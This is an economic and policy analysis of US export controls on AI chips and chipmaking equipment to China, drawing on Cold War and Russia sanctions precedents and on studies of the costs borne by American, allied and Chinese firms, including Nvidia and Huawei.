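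In the most notorious leak, a Soviet trading organisation with KGB links bought four milling machines from Toshiba Machine of Japan in 1981 for $17.4 million. The machines were two storeys high and could shape ship propellers 30 feet across smoothly enough to make submarines quieter, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case*. Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry that it was selling a simpler model, which CoCom allowed. The Norwegian state-owned firm Kongsberg supplied the computer controls, and the suppliers kept updating the software at the Soviet plant until 1984. Norway admitted the violation only in early 1987, and Japan had done so by that July, according to the CIA's *The Toshiba Case*. Congress responded in 1988 by banning imports from Toshiba Machine for three years.

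Four machines mattered so much because each could make propellers for years. In 1987 an expert panel called such tools "keystone equipment" in the National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* and distinguished them from finished products. The panel thought that losing a few units of most products did little military harm, because the Soviets could rarely copy something like a dense chip without the factory and skills needed to make it.

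The panel's reasoning supports today's controls on chipmaking equipment, but it gives less reason for confidence in the controls on AI chips. Soviet engineers often wanted Western chips to copy, whereas Chinese developers want Nvidia chips to use. Each chip that gets through adds computing power as soon as it is installed, so leaks are harmless only while they stay small.

### Why Soviet computing fell behind

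The Soviet Union long lagged behind the West in technology while CoCom's export controls were in place. The National Academies panel put it 5 to 10 years behind in most dual-use technology and saw no sign that it was catching up. *High-Performance Computing* (Goodman, Levin and colleagues), written after the Soviet collapse, found that the former Soviet chip industry still couldn't reliably mass-produce chips with more than about 30,000 transistors. Western firms were by then putting over a million on a chip.

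But the Soviet Union had still obtained a great deal of controlled technology. In 1981 a KGB officer code-named Farewell gave France papers on Soviet technology collection. They showed that agents and buyers had met more than 3,500 specific requests for Western hardware and documents between 1976 and 1980. The Soviets estimated that about 70 percent of what they obtained was subject to export controls. If they obtained that much and the gap remained, something besides the embargo must have been holding Soviet industry back.

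Goodman (1979), in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, traces the Soviet lag in computing to the country's policy and planning. In 1951 the Soviet Union had the first working stored-program computer in continental Europe, but its leaders then saw computers mainly as tools for scientific calculation, and the armed forces didn't press for more. IBM built over 14,000 machines in its 1400 series between 1960 and 1963, while the Soviet Union made perhaps 3,000 M-20 and M-220 computers in about 15 years.

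Soviet central planning made matters worse. Factories were rewarded mainly for the number of central processors they built, so managers neglected printers and storage. Because planners assigned their customers, managers also had little reason to help them. A repair that took hours or days in the United States could take a year. Moscow also kept its specialists from travelling abroad, so they missed much of what they could legally have learned. In the late 1960s the Soviet bloc decided to follow the design of IBM's System/360. It exhibited six models of the resulting family in 1973, nine years after IBM announced the original.

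The Soviet Union wasted even imported computers. Galeev and Sastry found in Soviet archives that a truck factory, military plants, the state tourism agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee had all tried to get the same IBM machine.

Studies disagree about how much the embargo widened the Soviet technology gap. Levin and colleagues report that even studies designed to find an effect of export controls on Soviet technology found no substantial evidence of one. They add that the gap persisted after Washington relaxed its controls in 1969 and after it tightened them again ten years later. The gap's persistence is weaker evidence than it looks, because the relaxation was limited. Under President Carter, for example, the United States refused a licence for the Cyber 76, a powerful American computer, as Time reported. *Minding the Gap*, a thesis on the 1960s, concludes instead that policies on both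 sides widened the gap far more than anyone had expected.

The two views are compatible. Soviet planning probably created the lag, and the embargo made it harder to catch up by leaving Soviet engineers to copy machines that the West was about to replace. Nobody can say how much each contributed to the lag, because there is no way to observe how Soviet computing would have developed with free access to IBM's technology.

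China has fewer of these weaknesses. Galeev and Sastry note that, unlike the Soviet Union, it sells technology abroad, recruits specialists from firms such as TSMC and ASML, and controls materials that the chip industry needs. Levin and colleagues thought in 2023 that China shared some of the Soviet Union's organisational problems. That may be true of parts of its state sector, but its AI companies compete hard for customers, which Soviet computer factories never had to do. Central planning added to the effect of CoCom's embargo, so the chip controls have to achieve more on their own to hold China back as much.

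### When the target can buy elsewhere

Export controls can also damage the industry of the country that imposes them. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) cites James Lewis of CSIS, who documented controls that backfired and made it harder to keep a technological lead. The usual example is communications satellites. In the 1990s American satellite makers helped China investigate failed rocket launches, and Congress concluded that this help had given China missile know-how. From 1999 it put commercial satellites under the State Department's arms-export rules, which also covered sales to allies.

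Foreign buyers now faced delays and uncertainty whenever a satellite had American parts. The European manufacturer Alcatel Space, later Thales Alenia Space, began to offer satellites marketed as free of controlled American parts, and Chinese rockets launched several of them. American manufacturers lost market share over the next decade. The controls were only partly responsible, since European firms were improving anyway and satellite orders slumped after the telecoms crash of the early 2000s. But Congress found the damage serious enough to let the President move most commercial satellites back to the Commerce Department's list from 2013, while keeping the ban on China.

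The satellite controls partly worked as a means of denial. Chinese rockets lost most of their Western business because nearly all Western satellites had American parts. But the controls did not keep China out of satellite making, and by 2008 it had built and launched communications satellites for Nigeria and Venezuela.

The policy failed commercially because Europe could supply a close substitute. Nobody outside the reach of American rules sells a close substitute for Nvidia's best chips, so the policy is a poor comparison for the current controls on China. It is a better comparison for the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule, because that rule's caps would have given many friendly countries a reason to look for a supplier that didn't need Washington's permission.

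Russia's case shows that chips can still get through an embargo that many countries join. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all restricted chip sales to Russia. Russian chip imports fell at first and then largely recovered, as traders in China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates resold Western-designed chips at a markup. Investigators have since found Western chips in Russian missiles and drones, including some made after the controls began.

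Trade data show the same adjustment across the Russian economy. Felbermayr and colleagues cite estimates from *The Global Sanctions Data Base* (2025) that trading with China, India and Turkey became much cheaper for Russia after the invasion, so this trade grew by more than rerouting would explain. The study suggests that the gains may offset the sanctions and even leave Russia better off. It covers trade in general, so it can't show how far Russia made up for lost chips.

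Most of the chips that Russia needs for weapons are small, cheap and common in consumer goods. Goodman and colleagues warned in the early 1990s that ordinary microprocessors were hard to control because manufacturers made them in huge numbers and tens or hundreds would fit in a suitcase. AI chips are easier to control in some ways, because very few companies sell them and a developer needs thousands of them in heavy servers with a large power supply. But each chip is worth tens of thousands of dollars, so smuggling even small lots is profitable.

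### How the chip controls compare

Researchers have linked the success of sanctions to many conditions. The five below also matter for denial, because each affects whether the target can get the goods or do without them. The statistical support for such lists is uneven. Drury (1998), in *Revisiting "Economic Sanctions Reconsidered"*, reanalysed the data of Hufbauer and his co-authors and found problems serious enough to affect their policy advice. Later tests by Hufbauer's team did not confirm several factors that the team still considers important. The ratings in the table are therefore judgements about each case, not measurements.

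| Condition | Soviet computers | US satellites | Russia's chips | AI chips for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few alternative suppliers | Mostly met | Not met | Not met | Met for the fastest chips |
| Allied participation | Partly met | Not met | Mostly met | Partly met |
| Narrow scope | Partly met | Not met | Not met | Mostly met |
| Effective enforcement | Partly met | Mostly met | Not met | Partly met |
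| Target slow to adapt | Met | Not met | Not met | Partly met |

The chip controls are strongest in limiting China's access to alternative suppliers, because TSMC, ASML and the memory makers are chokepoints. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that this advantage matters less than it did in the Cold War, when computing power depended almost entirely on hardware. AI developers can now get more out of the chips they have by improving their software. Denying China chips therefore slows its AI development less than it otherwise would, but better software doesn't give China another supplier.

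The evidence supports Washington's efforts so far to secure allied participation. Felbermayr and colleagues conclude that multilateral sanctions have much stronger effects than unilateral ones, and that pressure on third countries reduces their trade with the target. For Cuba, this indirect loss of trade was larger than the direct loss. The foreign direct product rule puts this kind of pressure on chipmakers everywhere. But partners that comply only under pressure may stop when they can, and Chatham House argues that Washington's frequent policy changes have made it hard for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan to plan.

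Research on scope is mixed, finding that complete trade bans work better than partial ones but that sanctions aimed at particular people or sectors usually work better than broad ones. When the aim is to deny a country technology, a short control list is practical because officials can enforce it and keep it up to date, and Levin and colleagues recommend one. The performance thresholds for AI chips are narrow in this sense, but the growing restrictions on equipment, memory and named companies are less so.

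Enforcement gets a middling rating. Sabatini and Isard (2025) consider poor coordination across countries and government departments a general weakness of sanctions, and Galeev and Sastry think CoCom's most frequent failing was that it couldn't track goods after sale. BIS also has difficulty tracking AI chips after sale, and some reach China through third countries.

Time is the condition that Washington has handled worst. Targets adapt as sanctions continue. Iran, for example, raised its output of some farm products by up to 30 percent under trade sanctions. A chip industry takes far longer to build than a crop takes to grow, but BIS tightened its rules in stages, so Chinese developers could keep buying first the H800 and then the H20 while Chinese chip designers already knew that the foreign supply might end. A sudden and complete cutoff in 2022 would have denied China more computing power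 at first, but it would also have cost American sellers more and given Chinese firms an even stronger reason to replace them.

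## What have the controls cost the United States, its allies and other countries?

The most careful estimates of the controls' costs come from Entity List cases, where economists can compare affected companies with many unaffected ones. BIS has added Chinese organisations to the list on many dates, and each time some American suppliers lose a customer while their competitors do not. The chip thresholds leave few unaffected companies for such a comparison, so economists have to adjust the Entity List estimates before applying them to AI chips.

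### American suppliers to listed firms

The fullest study is the New York Fed's *Securing Technological Leadership?* (2024). Crosignani, Han and colleagues collected by hand the dates on which BIS put 732 Chinese companies, universities and institutes on the Entity List or on two related lists, one for military users and one for buyers that BIS could not verify. They then used a commercial database of supply relationships to identify the American companies that had been selling to the listed organizations. The share-price analysis covers 250 events between 2010 and 2022, involving 156 suppliers.

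They compared each affected supplier's accounts with those of companies of similar size in the same industry, from three years before the listing to three years after. The comparison companies had no listed customer at the time, but they also exported to China. The tariff war of 2018 and 2019, which hit exporters to China generally, should therefore have affected both groups.

Over the 20 days after a listing, the suppliers' shares fell 2.5 percent more than expected from movements in the wider market. That is an average loss of $857 million per supplier, or about $130 billion across all 156. The total is rougher than the percentage because a few very large companies could account for much of it, and because it counts each supplier once even though some went through several listings.

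The companies' accounts show a similar decline. Relative to the comparison group, revenue fell by 8.6 percent and the number of employees by 6.6 percent, while operating profit fell by a quarter of its average level. Spending on buildings and equipment did not change significantly. Crosignani and colleagues take this as a sign that the suppliers' long-term prospects were intact and that the suppliers adjusted by cutting staff. Banks reduced term loans to affected suppliers, charged them higher interest margins and lent for shorter periods, but did not change their credit lines.

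These estimates may be a little high for a typical listing, because the main analysis of the accounts overrepresents listings that investors took seriously. It leaves out the 17 of 156 cases in which a supplier's shares fell more at a later listing than at the first. With all the cases included, the results point the same way but are noisier.

The 8.6 percent revenue loss looks large given that Chinese firms made up only about 9 percent of an affected supplier's customers on average, although one customer like Huawei can be worth many small ones. The loss was this large partly because suppliers went further than the law required. After one customer was listed, they ended relationships with other, unlisted Chinese customers 50 to 75 percent more often than before and signed up 60 to 68 percent fewer new ones. A supplier can be liable if an unlisted customer passes goods on to a listed firm,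 and it may also expect BIS to list that customer next.

The American suppliers did not replace the lost business within three years. Their total number of customers fell, the number of American customers stayed about the same, and they won no larger share of customers in Europe or among American allies in Asia. The listed Chinese firms, however, replaced the American suppliers they lost with Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers hardly changed. They also seem to have bought more from existing suppliers outside the United States, whose revenue rose, especially in allied countries. In the study's first version, *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), those suppliers' profits rose too, but in the February 2025 revision only the increase in revenue is statistically significant.

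It is uncertain how much of this applies to AI chips, because a performance threshold closes a whole country to a product, whereas a listing removes only one customer. The share-price data also end in 2022, just as the chip controls began. The $130 billion does not measure the loss to the United States as a whole. Share prices reflect all the profits investors expect in future, so adding the fall to each year's lost revenue would count the same damage twice. Some of the shareholders live abroad, and a supplier loses more than the country does if an engineer it dismisses finds an equally good job at another American firm. The figure also excludes any benefit to the United States from whatever the listing denied to China.

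In CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, a reply to Marco Macchiavelli, a co-author of the New York Fed study, accepts that controls reduce American companies' sales but argues that the companies' position relative to foreign competitors matters more. On this view, the serious danger is that foreign firms undercut the controls, help China catch up and leave American companies facing new Chinese rivals. Relative position is a reasonable test, but the controls in the study don't do well on it, because foreign suppliers' revenue rose.

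A second study found losses beyond the banned sales. *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (Basker and Kamal, 2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, used records of individual export transactions to study the restrictions that the United States placed on exports to Russia in 2014. Affected companies became less likely to sell the targeted goods to Russia, as intended. But they also exported less of other products and sold less to other countries, and their average payroll fell. Russia's recession could explain weaker sales of other goods there, but it is a poor explanation for weaker sales elsewhere. The paper also found that the share of US exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024, so these side effects could now affect more trade.

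### Allied toolmakers

Customs data show who took over some of the lost business. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tracks monthly exports of 32 products in the chip supply chain from the United States, the European Union, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore and Malaysia between January 2017 and August 2024. It covers four rounds of American controls between June 2020 and November 2023, and compares exports of controlled products to China with exports of the same products to other countries and with exports of uncontrolled chip-industry products to China.

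American chip exports to China fell by about 22 percent on the paper's preferred estimate, though that result is only weakly significant. They fell by 36 percent on an estimate limited to trade that continued. American exports of chipmaking equipment did not change significantly. Equipment exports from the other producers rose by 66 percent, or roughly $11.5 billion a year above their earlier average. The EU's rose by 139 percent, Singapore's by 94 percent and Japan's by 65 percent.

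Taiwan was the exception, with its equipment exports to China falling by 38 percent and its chip exports by 26 percent. Bonnet and colleagues attribute these declines to Taiwan's close ties with the American chip industry. Taiwan therefore seems to have borne part of the cost of the American policy, while the Netherlands and Japan profited from it, at least for a time.

The paper converts these changes into equivalent taxes or subsidies. It assumes that a 1 percent rise in the cost of exporting cuts exports by 5 percent, so a 22 percent fall corresponds to a tax of a little over 4 percent. For American chips, the equivalent tax is 4 to 7 percent. For foreign equipment makers, the controls worked like a subsidy of 4.5 to 13 percent.

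The 66 percent figure probably overstates the controls' effect. China was spending heavily on new chip factories in the same years, and a surge in Chinese demand specifically for the controlled machines would produce the same pattern in the data. When Bonnet and colleagues allowed for changes in demand within broader product groups, the increase dropped to about 37 percent, which is still large.

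Some of the gain may also be temporary. Equipment exports rose by 28 percent after the October 2022 controls and by 74 percent after those of November 2023. By then the Dutch and Japanese governments had introduced their own controls, and Chinese buyers had reason to stock up before further controls, which would reduce their later purchases. The data end in August 2024, too soon to show whether exports then fell.

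ASML could not sell its most advanced machines to China, but Chinese customers reportedly ordered more of the older deep-ultraviolet models they could still buy. For the American toolmakers, the cost was mainly missed growth. Their exports to China held up, but their competitors' exports rose sharply, so they lost market share. The national figures may slightly overstate this loss, because Applied Materials, an American company, has a large manufacturing operation in Singapore and may have received some of Singapore's gain.

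The United States could limit such shifts by getting its allies to adopt the same rules at the same time. This may cost the allies less than it might seem. *Multilateral Export Control Regimes and Aggregate Exports* (Fan, Handley and Limão, 2026) found that countries in the same control regimes between 1965 and 2010 traded considerably more with each other than with non-members. The difference was about as large as the increase from a preferential trade agreement. But countries that trust each other enough to share controls might have traded more anyway. The finding may also apply less to the chip controls, which began as a unilateral American policy.

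### Nvidia

American customs data miss most of the trade in AI chips, which TSMC makes mainly in Taiwan, so Nvidia's accounts are a better source.

Nvidia's largest recorded loss came in April 2025, when BIS required a licence to export the H20 chip. Nvidia had already made or ordered large numbers of the chips, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and supplies it had promised to buy. The charge was about a tenth of that quarter's revenue. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the products, fell to 61 percent.

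Nvidia's lost sales are harder to estimate. In May 2025 the company expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 sales in the following quarter. In August, according to AlphaStreet's transcript of its earnings call, it thought it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in a quarter if political obstacles cleared. Over a full year, these quarterly figures would amount to $8 billion to $32 billion, or 4 to 15 percent of Nvidia's $216 billion revenue in the fiscal year to January 2026. Nvidia doesn't publish the H20's margin, but at 70 percent the lost profit would be roughly $6 billion to $22 billion.

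That range assumes Nvidia had nothing else to sell in place of the missing H20s. It also attributes the whole loss to Washington, which became less accurate after BIS approved sales again in August 2025. By that November, Nvidia had earned only about $50 million from H20s under licence, according to Game Industry Library (2025). Similarly, in 2026 Nvidia obtained licences to sell small amounts of the H200, but Beijing restricted purchases, and the company shipped only a fraction of what it was allowed to. It took another charge, of $0.4 billion, and sales to China made up less than 1 percent of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026.

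Meanwhile, the company as a whole grew very fast.

| Quarter ending | Nvidia's revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $44.1bn | 61% |
| July 2025 | $46.7bn | 72% |
| October 2025 | $57.0bn | 73% |
| January 2026 | $68.1bn | 75% |
| April 2026 | $81.6bn | 75% |
| July 2026 | $96.2bn | 75% |
| October 2026 | $115.8bn | 75% |

Nvidia's growth doesn't prove that the controls cost little, since the company might have grown faster with sales to China. The argument that scarce capacity limited its losses depends on whether other customers were waiting to buy the chips that China would have bought.

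In November 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that "cloud GPUs are sold out" (Nvidia, 2025), and the company was still describing supply constraints in the summer of 2026. Its commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Gross margins stayed at about 75 percent, so there is no sign that Nvidia had to cut prices to find buyers outside China. The accounts can't show whether it could have charged everyone more if Chinese customers had been bidding too.

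The write-downs show that the argument fails for older chips. Few customers outside China wanted the H20, though Nvidia sold about $650 million of them to an unrestricted customer abroad in the quarter to July 2025. The H200 is stronger evidence because Nvidia had sold it around the world. By 2026 most buyers wanted Nvidia's newer Blackwell systems, and the company ended up with more H200s and supply commitments than it could use. The shortage was of the latest chips, but Washington was willing to let China buy only older ones.

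Scarcity therefore seems to have protected Nvidia from most of the continuing loss but not from sudden changes in the rules. With enough notice, the company can use its manufacturing capacity to make chips for other customers, but it depends on Chinese buyers for the chips it has already made for China. The protection will also weaken if supply catches up with demand, which would be expensive for Nvidia because of its $390 billion of purchase commitments.

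The US government has gained almost no revenue to offset these losses. Its 15 percent share of $50 million in H20 sales would be $7.5 million. H200s bound for China must pass through the United States for inspection and incur a 25 percent tariff there. On sales of less than $0.9 billion in a quarter, that tariff raises at most about $0.2 billion. Nvidia says it bears the whole tariff because it has been unable to pass any of it on to customers. This fits the theory that a dominant seller bears most of a levy, but the sales are too few and too unusual to prove much.

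The controls have cost Nvidia's shareholders some profit, but the company's profit still rose by 58 percent in the fiscal year to January 2026, which included the H20 charge. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the quarter to October 2026. There is no sign that its workers have suffered the job losses that Crosignani and colleagues found at other suppliers. Its operating expenses in the quarter to July 2026 were 55 percent higher than a year earlier, partly because it spent more on pay and benefits. The difference is probably that Nvidia had other customers waiting to buy its chips, which most suppliers to listed Chinese firms didn't have.

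Huang's main complaint is that the controls will encourage Chinese alternatives and shut American companies out of the market for good (Fortune, 2025), a cost that quarterly accounts don't capture.

### Have the controls reduced research?

Two Washington think tanks have reached very different conclusions about whether losing sales in China leads American chip companies to spend less on research.

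*Decoupling Risks*, a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, estimates that American chip companies would lose $77 billion in sales in the first year if they lost the Chinese market entirely. That is the value of all the chips they sold there in 2024, when they supplied about half of China's $151 billion demand. The report assumes that research spending would stay at 17.7 percent of revenue, and so fall by $14 billion, and that jobs would fall in line with revenue. On those assumptions, the industry would lose more than 80,000 jobs, and the businesses that depend on it would lose almost 500,000.

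The lost sales go to competitors. South Korean firms gain the most, about $21 billion, mainly in memory chips. European firms gain $15 billion, Taiwanese firms $14 billion, Japanese firms $12 billion and Chinese firms $9 billion.

ITIF makes clear that this case is hypothetical. It describes a much broader policy than the actual controls, which don't restrict most ordinary chips. ITIF also assumes that Washington doesn't use the foreign direct product rule, without which Taiwanese or Korean firms could freely replace American suppliers. That assumption is false for the most advanced chips. The job figures are also high because they don't account for people who lose a job and find another.

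In ITIF's smallest scenario, the Entity List reduces the U.S. chip industry's Chinese revenue by 10 percent. The industry loses $7.7 billion in sales, a little over $1 billion in research spending and about 8,000 jobs. These figures are probably too low for the present controls, since Nvidia alone expected to lose about that much in sales in a single quarter of 2025. ITIF's next scenario, a 25 percent loss worth $19 billion, is near the middle of the annual range implied by Nvidia's estimates.

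In CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, Andreas Schumacher compared chip firms' research spending in the two years before and after each of two measures, the 2019 Huawei listing and the October 2022 controls. He studied the 30 firms in a leading chip-industry share index and used their earnings calls to identify which ones each measure had affected. After the Huawei listing, spending rose by about 30 percent at both affected and unaffected firms. After the 2022 controls, it rose by 68 percent at affected firms and by 27 percent at the others.

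Research at these firms grew quickly despite the 2022 controls, and one explanation Schumacher gives is that the companies affected were also the ones that profited most from the AI boom. He also points to government subsidies, the companies' continued work with leading customers and suppliers, and market positions strong enough to absorb a loss. The figures therefore don't mean that export controls encourage research, and the study can't show whether research would have grown even faster without them.

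The Huawei comparison is the more informative of the two, because no boom on that scale favoured the affected firms. Patent filings rose by 21 percent at affected firms and 12 percent at the others, so they also show no sign of harm. But the groups are small, and which firms count as affected depends on what managers chose to tell investors. Bonnet and colleagues cite another study that did find less innovation among American suppliers of controlled products.

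The two think tanks disagree mostly because they ask different questions. ITIF calculates the effect of losing all Chinese sales, assuming that research depends on revenue. CSIS examines much narrower controls at a time when revenue from other customers was rising. They only really conflict on whether research follows revenue as closely as ITIF assumes.

Nvidia's accounts suggest that its research spending doesn't change in proportion to revenue. Between the quarters ending in July 2025 and July 2026, revenue rose by 106 percent, while research spending rose by 66 percent, from about $4.3 billion to $7.1 billion. Research therefore fell from 9.2 to 7.4 percent of revenue. ITIF assumes a constant share, which it considers cautious because it says companies usually cut research by more than revenue when sales fall. Nvidia's research spending has followed revenue less closely than that, at least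 while sales were rising. ITIF's model could fit much better for a smaller company that depends on China and pays for research out of current sales.

### Data centres in South-East Asia

In November 2026 the costs reached companies in countries the controls did not target, when the new BIS rule on rented computing power hurt operators in South-East Asia that had built data centres for Chinese tenants.

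Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, according to a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz cited in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). Dell and Supermicro, which build servers around Nvidia's chips, have reportedly told customers in those countries that they can't deliver existing orders. Some operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks have put loans for related projects on hold.

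Nanos and colleagues, who write for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimate from public trade statistics that at least $11 billion of trade was involved in 2026. That figure is the value of the goods, some of which went on to China, so the region's loss should be much smaller. Chips are easy to move and other buyers want them, so an operator may recover most of what it paid for them. It is harder to get rid of a half-finished building, a long-term power contract or a loan that depends on a Chinese tenant's rent.

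Finished data centres with a power supply are scarce, and Nvidia names shortages of land, power and buildings as a limit on its growth. An operator that loses a Chinese tenant might therefore find another if it can still get chips. The halt makes this difficult because it reportedly covers whole countries, including operators that have never had a Chinese customer. American suppliers similarly dropped Chinese customers that BIS had not listed. Nvidia and the server makers can send the equipment to buyers elsewhere, so the operators and their lenders bear most of the loss.

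## Who pays inside China, and do the controls build up its chip industry?

The controls target Chinese AI developers, who pay more for computing power, wait longer for it and use engineers' time to adapt software to unfamiliar chips. Chinese taxpayers pay for subsidies meant to replace the missing imports. Chinese chipmakers gain, because developers who can't buy from Nvidia have to buy from them.

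### What developers pay

Huawei's Ascend chips are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. The research group Epoch AI compared the Ascend 950DT, Huawei's best current chip, with Nvidia's B300, assuming prices of about $20,000 and $40,000. The 950DT performs 2,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers and the B300 performs 13,500 trillion, so the same amount of arithmetic costs about 3.4 times as much on the Huawei chip. Memory bandwidth costs the same on both. Developers using the Huawei chip therefore pay much more to train models, which takes mostly arithmetic, and perhaps only slightly more to generate answers, where memory speed often matters more.

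Those prices may already be out of date. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 60 percent, telling customers that components were scarce. If $20,000 was the price before the rise, the chip now costs $32,000. At that price, arithmetic costs 5.4 times as much as on a B300, and bandwidth 1.6 times as much. The price rise moves money from one Chinese company to another, so it isn't a loss to China as a whole. The country's losses are the extra electricity, the engineers' time and the computing that developers go without.

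The extra electricity is considerable. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s and 170 megawatts of power for its equipment. That is 2.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, while an H100 in Nvidia's eight-chip server needs about 1.3. This comparison slightly overstates the difference, because the 170 megawatts also cover the site's networking and storage.

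Many developers can't get enough Ascend chips even at these prices. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reports that the older 910C had sold out by August 2026 and that Chinese chips still couldn't fully replace Nvidia's H200. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in a data centre of its own in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 320,000 of these chips in 2026, so this project would take about half the year's output.

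Software also makes it harder for Chinese developers to switch from Nvidia chips. Developers rely on kernels, short programs that carry out one operation on a chip, such as a matrix multiplication. Engineers tune each kernel to one chip design, and they have written most existing kernels for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. Epoch AI describes the Chinese equivalents of CUDA as "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable" and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least a few years. The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese labs still train their models largely on Nvidia chips and use more Chinese chips to run them.

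This cost should fall, because one company can do the work for many. At the end of September 2026, DeepSeek released free Ascend versions of kernels and tools that handle matrix multiplication, attention and communication between chips. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) see this as a trade, because Huawei has no leading AI lab to prove that its chips work and DeepSeek can't buy the computing power it needs. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027.

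### What listing does to a Chinese company

As on the American side, the best data come from the Entity List. For *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) started with 1,227 listed Chinese organisations and matched 660 of them to company accounts from 2012 to 2024 in a commercial database. Of those, 149 had enough data, including at least three years after the listing.

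Their main method, which the economists Callaway and Sant'Anna developed, suits a policy that hits firms at different times. It takes the firms BIS listed in a given year and measures how much an outcome such as revenue has changed since the year before the listing. It then subtracts the change at similar firms that BIS had not yet listed, and averages the results across years. A cruder method might also compare the newly listed firms with firms listed earlier. Revenue at those earlier firms may still be falling because of their own listing, which would hide some of the effect.

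| Outcome | Average change after listing |
|---|---|
| Intangible assets (patents, licences, goodwill) | −61% |
| Revenue | −58% |
| Cash | −51% |
| Total assets | −36% |
| Employees | −33% |
| Profit, solvency ratio | no significant change |

Revenue losses grew from 35 percent after one year to 82 percent after five, though only firms listed before 2020 have five years of data. Electronics and computer firms lost revenue fastest.

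The 58 percent fall in revenue at listed firms is nearly seven times the 8.6 percent that Crosignani and colleagues found at American suppliers. Listed firms shrank this much even though they had replaced their lost American suppliers with Chinese ones, so the replacements were probably poor substitutes. American suppliers may have lost more dollars per firm, because some of them are among the largest companies in the world, while the average Chinese company in the study had sales of about 700 million yuan ($100 million) before it was listed.

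The data leave out firms that closed or stopped reporting within three years, which makes the effect look too small and the finding on solvency almost inevitable. But the effect could also look too large, because Albertson and colleagues couldn't see whether listed firms moved business into new companies that BIS had not listed, as Huawei did when it sold Honor. The listed firm's revenue then falls while the business carries on under another name. Unlisted Chinese rivals may also have picked up some of the lost customers, so the loss to Chinese industry is surely well below 58 percent.

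The study doesn't cover the chip thresholds, and a company with $100 million in sales is a poor guide to Huawei, whose sales are more than a thousand times larger.

### Taxpayers and protected chipmakers

Beijing doesn't publish a total for its chip subsidies, and provinces, cities and state banks pay for much of them. The most visible part is the national chip fund, known as the Big Fund, which raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion (about $47 billion) in 2024. The fund buys shares in chip companies, so the state may get some of the money back. Other money has been lost, as in Wuhan, where the city had to take over a planned chip factory in 2020 after the company behind it, HSMC, ran out of funds without producing a chip.

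Some subsidies now go to users of Chinese chips. Provinces including Inner Mongolia have reportedly offered cheaper electricity to data centres that run on them, which shifts part of the developers' extra cost to taxpayers.

Chinese taxpayers may not be getting much innovation for their money. In *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*, Han, Jiang and Mei (2026) studied the Strategic Emerging Industries programme, an earlier Chinese industrial policy. Firms in the sectors it favoured had higher cash flow and share valuations afterwards, but their productivity and the quality of their innovation did not measurably improve.

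Huawei is the clearest winner. It expected about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. One of its chairmen, Eric Xu, said in September that Huawei's Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026), but this shows little because Nvidia now sells almost nothing there. The designer Cambricon is gaining too, and *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that analysts expect both companies to take much more of the domestic market. Investors also bid up two smaller designers, Moore Threads and MetaX, which listed in Shanghai in December 2025 and whose shares closed the first day at more than five times the offer price.

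Both US export controls and Beijing's own policy protect Chinese chipmakers from foreign competition. Tom's Hardware reports that Beijing has told Chinese technology firms to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad, so the chipmakers would keep some of their gains if the United States lifted its controls.

### More patents, lower profits

Much of the research on whether controls stimulate Chinese innovation relies on patent counts. Albertson and colleagues cite several studies in which firms spent more on research and filed more patents after being added to the Entity List. They also cite Liu and co-authors, who studied a 2007 American rule on exports with possible military uses in China. Chinese firms that had depended on the restricted goods raised their research spending by about 50 percent.

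Han and colleagues used citations between Chinese and American patents from 2000 to 2021 to measure how closely the two countries' technologies were linked. They also followed the finances of listed companies. In fields with weaker links, Chinese firms filed more patents but had lower profits, productivity and valuations, a pattern the researchers call "reinventing the wheel". They found little effect on American firms.

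Their results on sanctions are more worrying for Washington. Targeted Chinese firms and their customers became less profitable and innovated less, which conflicts with the studies that found more patenting at listed firms. But companies further up the supply chain became more productive and did more original research. Chinese toolmakers gain customers when Chinese chip factories can no longer rely on American suppliers, which is how the controls would be expected to build up the industry.

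Patents are a weak measure of useful innovation. An inventor has to show that an idea is new, but not that anyone will pay for it, and Chinese local governments spent years rewarding companies for filing. Citations and measures of originality are better, though they are poor evidence of whether a factory can use the idea. VoxChina's *AI Patents in the United States and China* finds that the two countries are converging in the number and direction of their AI patents, while Chinese patents still rely heavily on American frontier technology.

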